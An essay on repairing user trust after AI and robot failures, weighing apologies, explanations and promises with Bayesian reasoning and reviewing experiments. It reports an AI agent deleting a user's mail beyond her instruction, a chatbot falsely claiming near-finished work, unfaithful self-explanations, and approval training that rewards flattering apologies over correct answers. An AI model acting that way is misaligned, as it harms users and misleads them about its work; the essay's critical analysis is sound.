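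Some of this extra trust was reasonable, since a robot that detects its errors is more useful than one that doesn't. Admitting an error can also prevent confusion about who made it. One participant said of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". But the vague warning restored trust about as well as the full diagnosis and correction, even though a robot that can't detect errors could play the same warning after every move.

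### Quick, late and missing results

A programmer often learns within seconds that an AI's code is wrong, because it fails to run. If the AI apologises and claims to have fixed the fault, the programmer can check by running the code again, so an apology without a fix wastes perhaps a minute. The most useful repair is corrected code with a test that would fail if the fault were still there.

Seeing results quickly helps less when an agent acts faster than its user can stop it, as Yue's did, so it still matters that the agent asks for confirmation before acting. Code can also run and still produce wrong results. A payroll program that deducts slightly too much tax may run for a year before anybody notices.

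Users often can't tell quickly whether medical or legal advice was good. A contract clause may go untested until a dispute years later, and a patient may recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice. By the time users find out, the provider may have replaced the model, so they have learned about a system they no longer use.

After an error in such advice, a repair message should direct the user to a source or professional they can use to check the answer now. The provider should also contact everyone who received the same wrong answer, as a carmaker contacts owners when it recalls a faulty part. The provider can compare results from thousands of users, while each user may see only one.

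Some questions, such as the historical, interpersonal and political ones that Jones and colleagues cite, never get a clear answer. For example, nobody can find out whether a different message would have saved a friendship. In other cases, people could check the answer but don't. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants submitted work that lacked important details because the AI had left them out, even though the researchers offered a bonus for the best response.

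If users never learn whether a system's answers were correct, trust that was restored without good reason may never fade. Independent tests on similar questions with known answers are the best substitute for experience. Without them, a provider has little basis for telling users that its system has improved. An unprompted admission of error is especially valuable in these cases because it may be the only feedback the user gets.

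### What happens over months of use

People may keep using a system even after they discover serious errors. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users through diaries, interviews and visits in 2025. Errors did little to change how people used AI among those who felt it had made them more capable. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly told her that it had nearly finished an investor presentation, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She created the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

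A medical student in a study by Beacock and colleagues found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He kept using it, explaining, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." His trust may have been accurate all along, even though he relied on the chatbot a lot. But the researchers recruited only daily users, so they couldn't interview anyone who had given up after a failure.

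*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes more encouraging field research by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time while recognising its flaws. According to *Oops, I Did It Again*, the professionals learned to anticipate the AI's suggestions and make small adjustments. This is the kind of specific trust Lee and See recommend, and it may have developed because the professionals kept working with the same system and knew the job well.

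Only long field studies that begin with a failure can show how quickly people correct undeserved trust in ordinary use. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tracked gig drivers' trust in a scheduling aid outside the laboratory as they used it on seven days over two weeks. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) followed people's trust in a learning robot over five sessions. A study of repair would need to last months and record use as well as ratings. In the brick-fetching experiment by Naderi and colleagues, people became less willing to give the robot the task again after as few as two errors, although its apologies had restored some of their trust.

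Companies often release a fix to some users before others. During that delay, a company could apologize to a random half of the users still waiting, while independent experts check a sample of the system's later answers. Researchers could then count how many wrong answers users accept before the apology no longer increases their reliance on the system. If that takes two or three errors, an apology without a fix does little lasting harm in that kind of use. If the groups still differ after fifty errors, users need protection that doesn't depend on their own experience. The study would have to include people who stop using the system, and researchers would have to repeat it for uses in which people find out quickly, late or never whether an answer was right.

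## Whether explaining a failure keeps trust accurate

The main argument for explanation as a form of trust repair is that it can tell users when a system tends to be wrong, which is useful where they seldom find out whether an answer was right. An apology can only change trust in the system as a whole, whereas an explanation can give trust the specificity that Lee and See ask for. For example, a worker who learns that a robot misreads labels when its camera lens is dirty can check every box while it is dirty and check less once it is clean.

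Explaining a failure keeps trust accurate only if the explanation is true and a good system would give a different one from a bad system. True explanations often fail the second condition, and a language model's account of its own mistake may fail both.

### How far a message should change a user's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a message is worth. Suppose a system has failed, and its user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody has since fixed the fault. The system then sends a message. The chance of a fix, given the message, is:

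P(fixed | message) = P(message | fixed) × P(fixed) ÷ P(message)

Here P(message | fixed) is how often fixed systems send the message, and P(message) is how often all such systems send it, fixed or not.

If 50 of 100 failed systems have been fixed and all 100 send the same apology, half the apologies come from fixed systems, so a user should still put the chance of a fix at 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of the fixed systems and 20 per cent of the unfixed ones send a different message, 45 of those messages come from fixed systems and 10 from unfixed ones. A user who receives that message should raise the estimate to 45 in 55, or about 82 per cent. The two rates affect the estimate only through their ratio, here 4.5 to 1. A user who started at 10 per cent should go up to only 33 per cent.

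If a message would justify more trust in a system, then users should trust the system less when no message comes. In the second example, 5 fixed systems and 40 unfixed ones send nothing, so a user who hears nothing should lower their confidence that the system is fixed from 50 per cent to about 11.

Users don't know how often fixed and unfixed systems send such explanations, so they have to guess from experience with people. A colleague who gives a detailed cause for a mistake has usually looked into it. A language model can produce the same detail without any investigation, so a user who judges it like a colleague will be too confident that the fault is fixed. If the corrected system is right 90 per cent of the time and the uncorrected one 60, a user who is 82 per cent sure of a fix expects about 85 per cent of answers to be right. If unfixed systems send the explanation just as often as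 fixed ones, the user should expect only 75 per cent.

### A true explanation that suited good and bad aids alike

Dzindolet and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind in the last of their three 2003 studies. Students again looked for a camouflaged soldier with help from a "contrast detector", and some learned why the detector might make mistakes. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, quotes the wording: "Since shading from a tree sometimes take human-like forms, mistakes can be made".

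Students who had this explanation trusted and relied on the detector more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". They relied on inferior aids as much as on superior ones. In this series of experiments, a superior aid made half as many errors as a typical student, and an inferior one made twice as many. If a student would get 20 out of 100 slides wrong, using only the superior aid's answers would prevent 10 errors, while using only the inferior aid's answers would add 20.

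The explanation was equally true of both aids. Tree shadows can fool a good detector or a bad one, so by Bayes' rule the explanation should not have changed the students' opinion of their own aid. According to the review, they also saw the aid's cumulative performance after the first 100 slides, which did distinguish the two aids. The explanation probably weakened the effect of that information. A student who sees a detector report a soldier on an empty hillside may conclude that it is broken, but one who knows about tree shadows may attribute the error to how such detectors work. This corrected an overreaction to the superior aid's errors, but it also led students with the inferior aid to excuse errors that should have counted against it.

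Students could still have used the sentence on individual slides, by looking again when the detector reported a soldier near a tree. But it covers only false alarms, so it could not help with soldiers the detector missed. If most of the slides showed trees, it also applied to almost every slide. A statement of how often shadows caused false alarms, such as on 5 slides in 100 or on 20, would have differed between the two aids. Ding and colleagues had much the same problem with their chatbot, whose added explanations raised trust without giving new evidence that its answers were correct.

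### A robot that explains a refusal

A more recent experiment seems more favorable to explanations. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it declined. Half the players read "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. In both groups the robot was in fact helping someone leave, out of the player's sight, and it came to help the player after 30 seconds.

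| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Straight after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who had it regained nearly all their trust as the game went on. This recovery was warranted because the robot hadn't malfunctioned or failed the team, and the explanation gave players the fact they needed to see that.

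However, they had to accept the reason without evidence. The experiment had no group in which the robot gave the same reason while stuck in a corner, or in which it went on to work badly, so a false excuse might have restored just as much trust. "I'm busy" is also curt, and annoyance at the wording may account for some of the gap. On a longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and by 5.8 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are so close that they offer little evidence that the explanation helped.

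### Explanations that come with an answer

Language models usually explain an answer by arguing for it, which is different from explaining a failure. The two overlap after a mistake, when a chatbot offers a new answer with a new argument and the user has to decide whether to believe it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and a response to each from "Theta", a fictional language model. Theta was right half the time. Each response came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table below averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

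| Theta's answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, participants who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. Explanations made participants agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, and participants agreed with Theta more often when it was right than when it was wrong only if they saw sources.

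Participants couldn't tell good arguments from bad. On a seven-point scale, they rated Theta's justification 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for each answer, which made it easy to get a plausible case for the wrong one. However, they note that ChatGPT wrote similar responses when they asked it only the question.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction was strong evidence of an error, but it reduced agreement only from 83 to 70 per cent. Training a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate would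 remove this clue.

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants judged a model's reasoning after researchers had introduced various errors. Omissions hardly affected how much participants agreed with or trusted the model. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning.

Asking for more explanation may not help either. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again, this time with prompts such as requests for a step-by-step account or for reasons the answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

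Links help only people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants in the larger experiment never did. When Theta was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they had opened a source and 24 per cent if they hadn't. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do.

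### Liking an explanation

People often prefer explanations, and designers can mistake this preference for evidence that explanations work. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching when she wanted something like engineering, cited an article that didn't exist, or gave a doubtful time for a reservation. Participants then chose between two apologies shown side by side. A rote apology was little more than "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm, and an explanatory one said how the mistake had happened.

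Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but for the careers advice they favoured empathic ones, which acknowledged how the advice might make someone feel. For the invented article, they had no clear preference.

These choices can help a designer avoid irritating people after a mistake, but they don't show whether participants' trust was calibrated, which the researchers didn't set out to measure. Every apology came with the same successful correction, and every conversation ended with Alice satisfied. Participants had no further answers to accept or reject, and no unreliable chatbot to compare with this one.

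People may prefer explanations that help them less. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could end up with the version that protected people least from the AI's errors.

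### When the model's account of its error is wrong

One of the apologies to Alice blamed "historical stereotypes and societal biases that are present in my training set". The researchers wrote that sentence, but chatbots write similar ones. The explanation is a reasonable guess about language models in general, but a chatbot that gives it has not searched its training data and can't know that this was why it suggested nursing to Alice.

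Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. How convincing an explanation sounds does not show whether it is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says that models' explanations of themselves probably do not come from genuine introspection, and warns that a model may justify a wrong answer with a coherent but misleading story. It also points out that the same question can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. If a user asks twice about one mistake and receives two incompatible causes, at least one must be false.

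Nobody can check faithfulness by comparing an explanation with a readable record of the model's reasoning, because no such record exists. Researchers look for indirect signs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one method:

1. Ask the model for a decision and an explanation. In the paper's example, it reads that Jordan stayed late at work and takes this as generous.
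2. Change one detail, such as adding the word "secretly", and ask again.
3. If the decision changes, see whether the new explanation mentions the detail.

If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit but its explanation still describes a generous colleague, the explanation has left out what changed the answer. The test can detect only influences that someone thinks to vary, and a single result is noisy. Other tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

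Some evidence favours explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), AI models tried to predict what another model would do, with and without its explanation. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This comes close to what a user needs after a failure, which is a better idea of what the system will do next. But even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. The predictors were also AI models rather than people, and the result concerns a model's behaviour in general, whereas the user most needs to foresee its errors.

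Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied explanations of errors directly. Six language models read three students' exam answers about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and most of the models tended to attribute it to an adult. Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the models what had led to their choices.

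When the models were given the answers without any context, only 23 per cent of DeepSeek V4's matches were correct, below the rate expected from guessing, yet its stated confidence averaged 88 per cent. No other model was less accurate or more confident. Its explanations could still suggest that it understood its mistake, since 68 of the 114 referred to stereotypes.

A model that is often wrong has more errors to admit, so this doesn't show that self-criticism goes with poor judgement. Claude Fable 5 matched all three writers in 33 of its 36 sessions without context and had few errors to explain, while DeepSeek V4 did so in 3 of 42. The task used only three texts, so the ranking of the models also means little outside it. But a user who read one of DeepSeek's frank explanations and expected better judgement next time would have been disappointed.

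The confession may even have been correct, since treating formal writing as a sign of age is a stereotype that fits the errors. In some sessions, Lee reminded the models beforehand that writers adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. Two models improved, one by 21 points, but the three weakest showed no detectable change. So a model can describe a fault correctly and still have it. The experiment also suggests a way to test any diagnosis a model offers, which is to turn it into an instruction, rerun the same cases in new conversations and count the errors.

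Ordinary software records are often a better source than the model. With Summer Yue's agent, a program could automatically check whether the summary still contained her instruction and include the result in the message to the user.

### What a useful explanation contains

To decide whether to follow a system in a particular case, a user has to compare how often the system is right in similar cases with how often they would be right themselves. An explanation of a failure helps if it improves that comparison. It therefore has to include the conditions under which the system fails, how often it fails under them, and some way for the user to check.

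The user must be able to recognise the condition before relying on the answer. A user can see that a photograph is blurred, but "I sometimes misunderstand complex questions" doesn't identify which questions are affected.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to keep trust accurate by explaining an AI's failures. In the study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment. This group differed from people who had seen no examples of the AI's output in how closely their trust in individual assessments matched its performance, but only on three of six benchmarks. The set of cases people saw mattered far more than what they had been told. The warning was true, but a person looking at one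 picture can't tell whether the AI would have assessed a slightly rotated copy differently.

Even when an explanation names a condition that users can recognise, they also need to know how often the system fails under it. Suppose that two systems are always right about clear photographs, and that 20 in every 100 photographs are blurred. The first system is right about 50 per cent of the blurred ones and the second about 85 per cent. The explanation "I sometimes misread blurred photographs" is true of both. A user who is right about 75 per cent of the blurred photographs, and who responds to the explanation by judging all of them personally, gains five correct answers per hundred photographs with the first system but loses two with the second.

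An explanation is better evidence of a fix when users can check it, for example by opening a source, running a test or inspecting a part, because an unfixed system is less likely to pass. If 95 per cent of fixed systems pass a test and only 5 per cent of unfixed ones do, then by Bayes' rule a pass raises the probability that a system has been fixed from 50 to 95 per cent, however plainly the system reports it. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study worked similarly, because the linked pages tended to contradict wrong answers.

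None of these experiments gave people all three. The closest support comes from research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, as summarised in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). They found that explanations showing where and why an AI might fail improved decisions about when to rely on it more than general accounts of its reasoning did. Similarly, the counter-explanations that helped highly trusting doctors gave them reasons to doubt a particular answer.

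For the warehouse robot, a full explanation might read: "I misread this label because my camera lens is smudged. In tests, I misread 8 labels in 100 with a smudged lens and 1 in 100 with a clean one. Please wipe the lens and check the boxes I have loaded since ten o'clock." The manufacturer has to test the robot with dirty cameras to learn how a smudge affects the error rate before it can write this explanation.

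Developers of general-purpose chatbots have a harder job because they can't list every condition in which a model fails, but they can still list the conditions for common failures. After a chatbot invents a reference, it could report how often its references on that subject have turned out to be real and link to a library catalogue. When nobody knows the cause of an error, the chatbot should say so to be accurate, then give the error rate for similar tasks and a way to check the next answer. People may well prefer a confident explanation about training data.

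## Whether a promise of improvement can be believed

A promise, unlike an explanation, is about the next attempt rather than the last one. OpenClaw's apology to Summer Yue ended with "It won't happen again". From a person, such words are often good evidence, because people usually mean to keep their promises and feel bound by them. A machine can produce the same sentence when nothing about it has changed and nobody intends to change it.

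### What promising requires

Someone who sincerely promises to return a book on Friday intends to return it and takes on an obligation to the lender, who can complain if the book doesn't arrive. A promiser must also be able to keep the promise, which is why nobody can sensibly promise that Friday will be sunny.

Saying the words of a promise isn't enough to make one. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, give the example of a sleeper who mutters "I promise to visit you" and has promised nothing. Philosophers call promises, assertions and warnings speech acts, which people can perform by saying, and meaning, that they are performing them. On the usual account, speech acts require intentions.

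Green and Michel think that an objective is enough, and that a system can have one without being conscious. The system must represent how things should be, for example that a marble should be in a bowl, and treat this as something to bring about. It also needs enough perception and reasoning to tell marbles from dice and to infer that a marble in the bowl isn't in a cup elsewhere.

Green and Michel then argue that such a machine can speak as a proxy. A tax official who writes to demand $198 in unpaid tax makes the demand on behalf of the State of Missouri. They imagine police robots that stop speeding drivers, ask about the circumstances and decide between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. When one of these robots warns a driver, the police department has likewise warned the driver, provided the warning falls within the department's commitments. Green and Michel claim only that engineers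 could build such machines, and knew of none that existed.

Their examples are assertions, warnings and demands, and they doubt that the argument extends to apologies, which require remorse. It seems more likely to extend to promises, because they require an intention rather than a feeling. But a proxy can only pass on commitments that somebody has made. If a chatbot says "I'll be more careful next time" and its company has made no such commitment, the chatbot has none to pass on.

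### Who answers for a chatbot's promise

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, also treats machine speech as proxy speech, for which law or convention can assign responsibility. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this still leaves nobody responsible for the words when a system keeps learning after the customer has bought it.

Löhr imagines a household assistant, Alexa 2.0, which Amazon sells with a warning that it may need a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Another time, it finds a recipe for two when the owner has five guests, and it promises to find a better one. Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible if socks arrive instead of chocolate, if the device makes racist remarks, or if it still makes the same mistakes after months of use. But Löhr thinks Amazon isn't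 responsible for the cold dinner, because the device isn't defective and no technician can make it learn a particular lesson.

The gap is especially awkward for promises because people owe them to someone in particular. A whole community can demand an answer when a driver injures a pedestrian, but if I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you are the one who can complain. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really promise or assert anything, which would leave us with no words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

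Löhr is right that a company can't control every sentence its chatbot produces, but it can decide how readily the chatbot makes promises. If Amazon knows that its technicians can't ensure the assistant will learn from a mistake, it can train the assistant to say "I may get this wrong again". A company that lets the assistant promise anyway has been careless, even if it couldn't foresee that particular promise. The company could also give the task to a part of the system that doesn't learn, such as an ordinary timer that switches on the oven. Holding the chatbot responsible would do little for the owner, because the chatbot can't pay for the dinner and loses nothing by breaking a promise.

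### What would have to change

"I won't do that again" can be true only if something has changed by the next attempt and stays changed for as long as the promise applies.

| System | What would have to change | Who could keep the promise | What could undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted robot | Its program, its parts or its surroundings | The manufacturer or maintenance staff | Wear, dirt or new conditions |
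| Robot that learns on the job | What it has learned, by enough to alter what it does in similar cases | The robot in part, and whoever supervises its learning | Later learning |
| Chatbot without memory | The model or its standing instructions | The company; the chatbot only within one conversation | A later update |
| Chatbot with memory | A saved note that the system retrieves and follows | The chatbot in part, and the company that runs the memory | Deletion, or a failure to retrieve or follow the note |
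| Model that the company later retrains | The training, with a check for the old fault | The company | The next version |

A learning robot can make a real adjustment and still fail. After dropping a cup, it might tighten its grip too little to hold the next cup, or enough to crush it. The robot can't confirm that it has solved the problem until it tries again, preferably in a simulation or with an expendable cup.

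A chatbot without memory can sometimes keep a promise for a while. The model itself normally doesn't change during a conversation, but it reads its own earlier words before each reply, so "I'll use metric units from now on" can work much like an instruction from the user. The effect ends with the conversation, or earlier if the system condenses the text and drops the promise, as happened to Yue's instruction.

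A promise that relies on memory holds only if the system saves the right note, retrieves it when it matters and follows it. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three work about 86 per cent of the time, so the promise fails on roughly one occasion in seven. The user may be able to read the saved note, but that confirms only the first step. A program outside the model that blocks every deletion until the user clicks "approve" would be much safer, because it would work even if the memory failed.

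Retraining may fix one fault but bring back another. Only the company can keep a promise of improvement from one version to the next, by saving the failed case and similar ones and testing each new model on them before release.

### Promises made at the moment of decision

The timing of a promise can strongly affect people even though it gives them no information about whether anyone has fixed the fault. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, analysed the choices of 319 people in an online simulation of an office. A robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour through another room. A fire alarm then went off, and the person had 30 seconds to get out by following the robot, following an exit sign or finding another route.

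When the robot gave no message, 71 per cent of people followed it during the alarm if it had earlier taken the direct route to the meeting room, and 24 per cent if it had taken a detour. Other groups experienced the detour and then saw a message. "I promise to be a better guide next time", shown on arrival at the meeting room, didn't significantly increase the share who followed. "I promise to be a better guide this time", shown during the alarm, raised that share to about the level for the direct route. An apology also worked only when it came late, although the early and late apologies didn't differ significantly from each other.

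Nayyar and Wagner (2018) report in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* that 40 per cent of people in the earlier results followed the robot after an early message and 79 per cent after a late one. In their own repetition, the figures were 23 and 70 per cent. When the late message disappeared after three seconds, 53 per cent followed, which fits the idea that people have to read and absorb it. Without an emergency, 42 per cent followed after an early message and 50 per cent after a late one, a difference too small to show an effect of timing.

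Robinette and colleagues suggest that "next time" may never come, whereas "this time" is a definite commitment. That is plausible, but they changed the promise's wording along with its timing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Both teams also excluded participants who couldn't identify the message afterwards: 29 per cent in the first experiment and 234 of 558 in the second. Someone who ran straight for the exit sign could easily have missed a late message and been excluded, which would make late messages look more persuasive than they were. Early messages wouldn't have had this problem because they appeared before anyone had chosen a way out.

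The late promise also wasn't better evidence than the early one. The robot led everyone towards the same exit in the emergency, whatever it had said, and no group received the late promise from a robot that then took another detour. People also followed a robot whose message read "This exit is closer", although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Robinette and colleagues recommend that robots address a mistake at the next decision instead of immediately. This is good advice for a repaired robot, but a robot that is still faulty would make an empty promise when people have the least time to question it.

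### When a machine breaks its promise

Sebo and colleagues had a small humanoid robot called Echo break a promise during a game. Echo and the participant each fired at asteroids for points over ten rounds. Occasionally, one of them received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the other player for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but it did so during that round. It presented this as either accidental ("Oh no! I hit the wrong button!") or deliberate ("Yes! You're immobilized!"), and afterwards it either apologised or denied having done it. In the next round, the participant received a power-up.

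| How Echo reacted | What it did afterwards | Participants who immobilised Echo at their first chance |
|---|---|---|
| As if by accident | Apologised | 14.3% |
| As if by accident | Denied it | 28.6% |
| As if on purpose | Apologised | 30.0% |
| As if on purpose | Denied it | 60.0% |

Blasting the asteroids earned participants about 90 points on average and immobilising Echo earned about 58, so people who took revenge usually scored lower. But the desire for revenge didn't last. By the participants' second chance, in round six, whether Echo had seemed to act on purpose no longer made a significant difference.

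Both apologies included "It won't happen again", a new promise from a robot that had just broken one. The experiment can't show what effect this new promise had, because no group heard an apology without it. The experiment also had no group that played against an Echo that had promised nothing, so some of the anger may have come from being immobilised rather than from the broken promise.

Afterwards, 20 participants said they had promised in return not to immobilise Echo. Of these, 18 never immobilised it, compared with about half of the other 62, even though Echo had already broken its own promise. Sebo and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been more trusting. People who had immobilised Echo may also have been less willing to say later that they had promised not to. But if promising did restrain some participants, that helps explain why people take promises seriously. Echo's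 promise had no such effect on Echo, because the researchers had decided in advance what it would do.

A robot can lose more trust by breaking a promise than by failing without having made one. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly failed by saying one thing and conveying another through its behaviour. People trusted the robot significantly less when it had promised to improve and then failed again than when it had given a general apology. This response is reasonable, because a broken promise shows that the robot's statements about itself are unreliable as well as its work.

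Other research seems to favour promises. In Karli and colleagues' experiment, reported in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a promise to do better raised trust more than a simple explanation of the failure did. The two results are compatible if a promise raises trust at first but makes it fall further when the robot fails again. A designer who measured trust only straight after the promise would miss that later fall. Promises were also among the four strategies that failed to restore trust fully in Esterwood and Robert's experiment with three failures.

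A promise may change people's view of a machine's intentions more than their view of its abilities. *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, a study of unmanned ground vehicles, reports preliminary results in which promises helped restore people's belief that the vehicle meant well, but not that it was capable or had integrity. People were right not to expect better driving from a promise alone. Making a robot look more human may not help, since *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that when both kinds of robot made promises, people thought a human-like robot was less benevolent than a machine-like one.

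### What can back a promise

People seem to find a technical change more convincing than a promise. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a promise to do better, given just before the AI's accuracy recovered, restored no more trust than saying nothing. One participant distrusted the AI because "it was doing its best already", and another thought a machine's promise couldn't be authentic. Pareek and colleagues also cite research by Albayram and colleagues in which people ranked "I promise to do better" among the least believable promises.

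By contrast, when the AI announced an update to its model, participants trusted it more than they had before its accuracy fell, although it was no more accurate than it had been then. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers and invented the update, and they added a six-second delay to make the announcement more convincing. Participants were sensible to want a reason for the improvement, but they could not check the one they were given.

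A promise of improvement is informative only if fixed systems are more likely to make it than unfixed ones, by the same Bayesian reasoning that applies to explanations. "I'll do better" is uninformative because any system can output it. A company can make the promise more informative by tying it to a version change, a test or a payment.

A new version number shows that something has changed, but not that the fault has been fixed. A company that updates its model every month issues a new number whether or not it has fixed the fault. The number becomes useful if the company also publishes a list of fixed faults and adds a fault only after the new version has passed a test for it.

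A good test uses new cases similar to the one that failed, because developers can fix the case a user complained about without fixing the others. They also have to test the version that users will get. For OpenClaw, the maintainers could run the agent on 100 different inboxes large enough to trigger compaction and count how often it asks for approval before deleting anything. Even if it asks every time, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. A user could accept that rate for newsletters, but perhaps not for legal correspondence.

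Compensation can also be informative because it makes a false promise expensive. Suppose 100,000 customers have run into a fault, and a company expects to earn an extra $40,000 by promising them that it won't recur. The company offers $20 to anyone who runs into it again. If 1 per cent do, the company pays $20,000 and still gains. If 30 per cent do, it pays $600,000. The offer makes money only if fewer than 2 per cent of customers run into the fault again, so a company that knows it hasn't fixed the fault has a strong reason not to make the offer. The offer can therefore give customers some evidence of a fix even before anyone claims the money.

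This works only if customers notice the fault and can easily claim. If one affected customer in twenty claims, the company with the 30 per cent recurrence rate pays only $30,000, and its false promise becomes profitable. A guarantee against deleted mail is therefore more informative than one against wrong legal advice, because a customer may not discover the legal mistake for years.

To make a promise of improvement believable, a payment also has to depend on whether the machine fails again. Sebo and colleagues cite research on people finding that apologies worked better with larger amends, and Uber's customers spent more after a coupon than after an apology alone. A coupon for a late ride makes up for some of the harm, but the company pays for it whether or not the next car is on time, so it gives little evidence of improvement.

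### If a promise is only a forecast

A defender of machine promises could avoid the dispute about intentions by treating "I won't do that again" as only a forecast. A weather forecast is useful without expressing an intention, and a forecast of a robot's behaviour could be just as useful.

However, treating a system's promise as only a prediction takes something from the user. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a dry day owes nothing to the people who get wet, but someone who makes a promise has to act to make it come true and owes the other person something if it doesn't. A user who hears "I promise" may count on that effort and redress, so a system that offers only a prediction should phrase it as one.

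A robot's promise should also be accurate, and "never again" is a very bold forecast. A robot that misreads one label in 100 has only about a 37 per cent chance of reading the next 100 without an error. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to misread no more than about one label in 2,000. An accurate forecast would usually give a rate, a period and the conditions, such as "I expect to misread about one of the next 100 labels if my lens stays clean".

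A system must also be able to predict that a failure may recur, because if it predicts improvement after every failure, its predictions don't help users judge when improvement is likely. If nobody had tested OpenClaw's new rule, the accurate message to Yue would have been that the agent might lose her instructions again in the next long session.

Someone also has to check how often these promises hold, as with any stated level of certainty. If a system tells 1,000 users that an error won't recur within a month and it recurs for 300 of them, the system should have given them about a 70 per cent chance of avoiding it. The company should also withdraw the forecast if it replaces the model before the month ends, unless the new version has passed the same test.

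## Whether training on user approval produces empty repair

A language model generated OpenClaw's promise, "It won't happen again", from patterns it learned in training. Nobody wrote the sentence for it, although a company can decide which promises its robot makes. Training usually includes rewarding replies that people like. If people like apologies and seldom check whether anything has changed, this could produce models that apologise well but fix little, even if nobody at the company intends it.

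### From ratings to replies

Approval training means training a model to produce answers that users or raters score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good example replies. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Some companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.
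3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, so that it can score replies nobody has rated.
4. The first model writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring replies more likely.

People are too slow and expensive to score every reply in the last step, so a reward model scores the replies instead and inherits people's blind spots. Training rarely rewards user approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among the company's reward signals, along with whether users like the answer.

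Suppose a chatbot misreads a contract, the user complains, and the chatbot writes two replies. One is "I'm so sorry for the confusion. I've gone through the contract again, and the notice period is 60 days", which is wrong. The other is "The notice period is 90 days, because clause 14 overrides clause 6", which is right. A hundred raters compare them. Twenty look up the clauses and choose the correct reply. The other 80 judge by tone, and three-quarters of them prefer the apology, so it wins by 60 votes to 40.

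A typical reward model turns votes into scores with this formula:

P(apology preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

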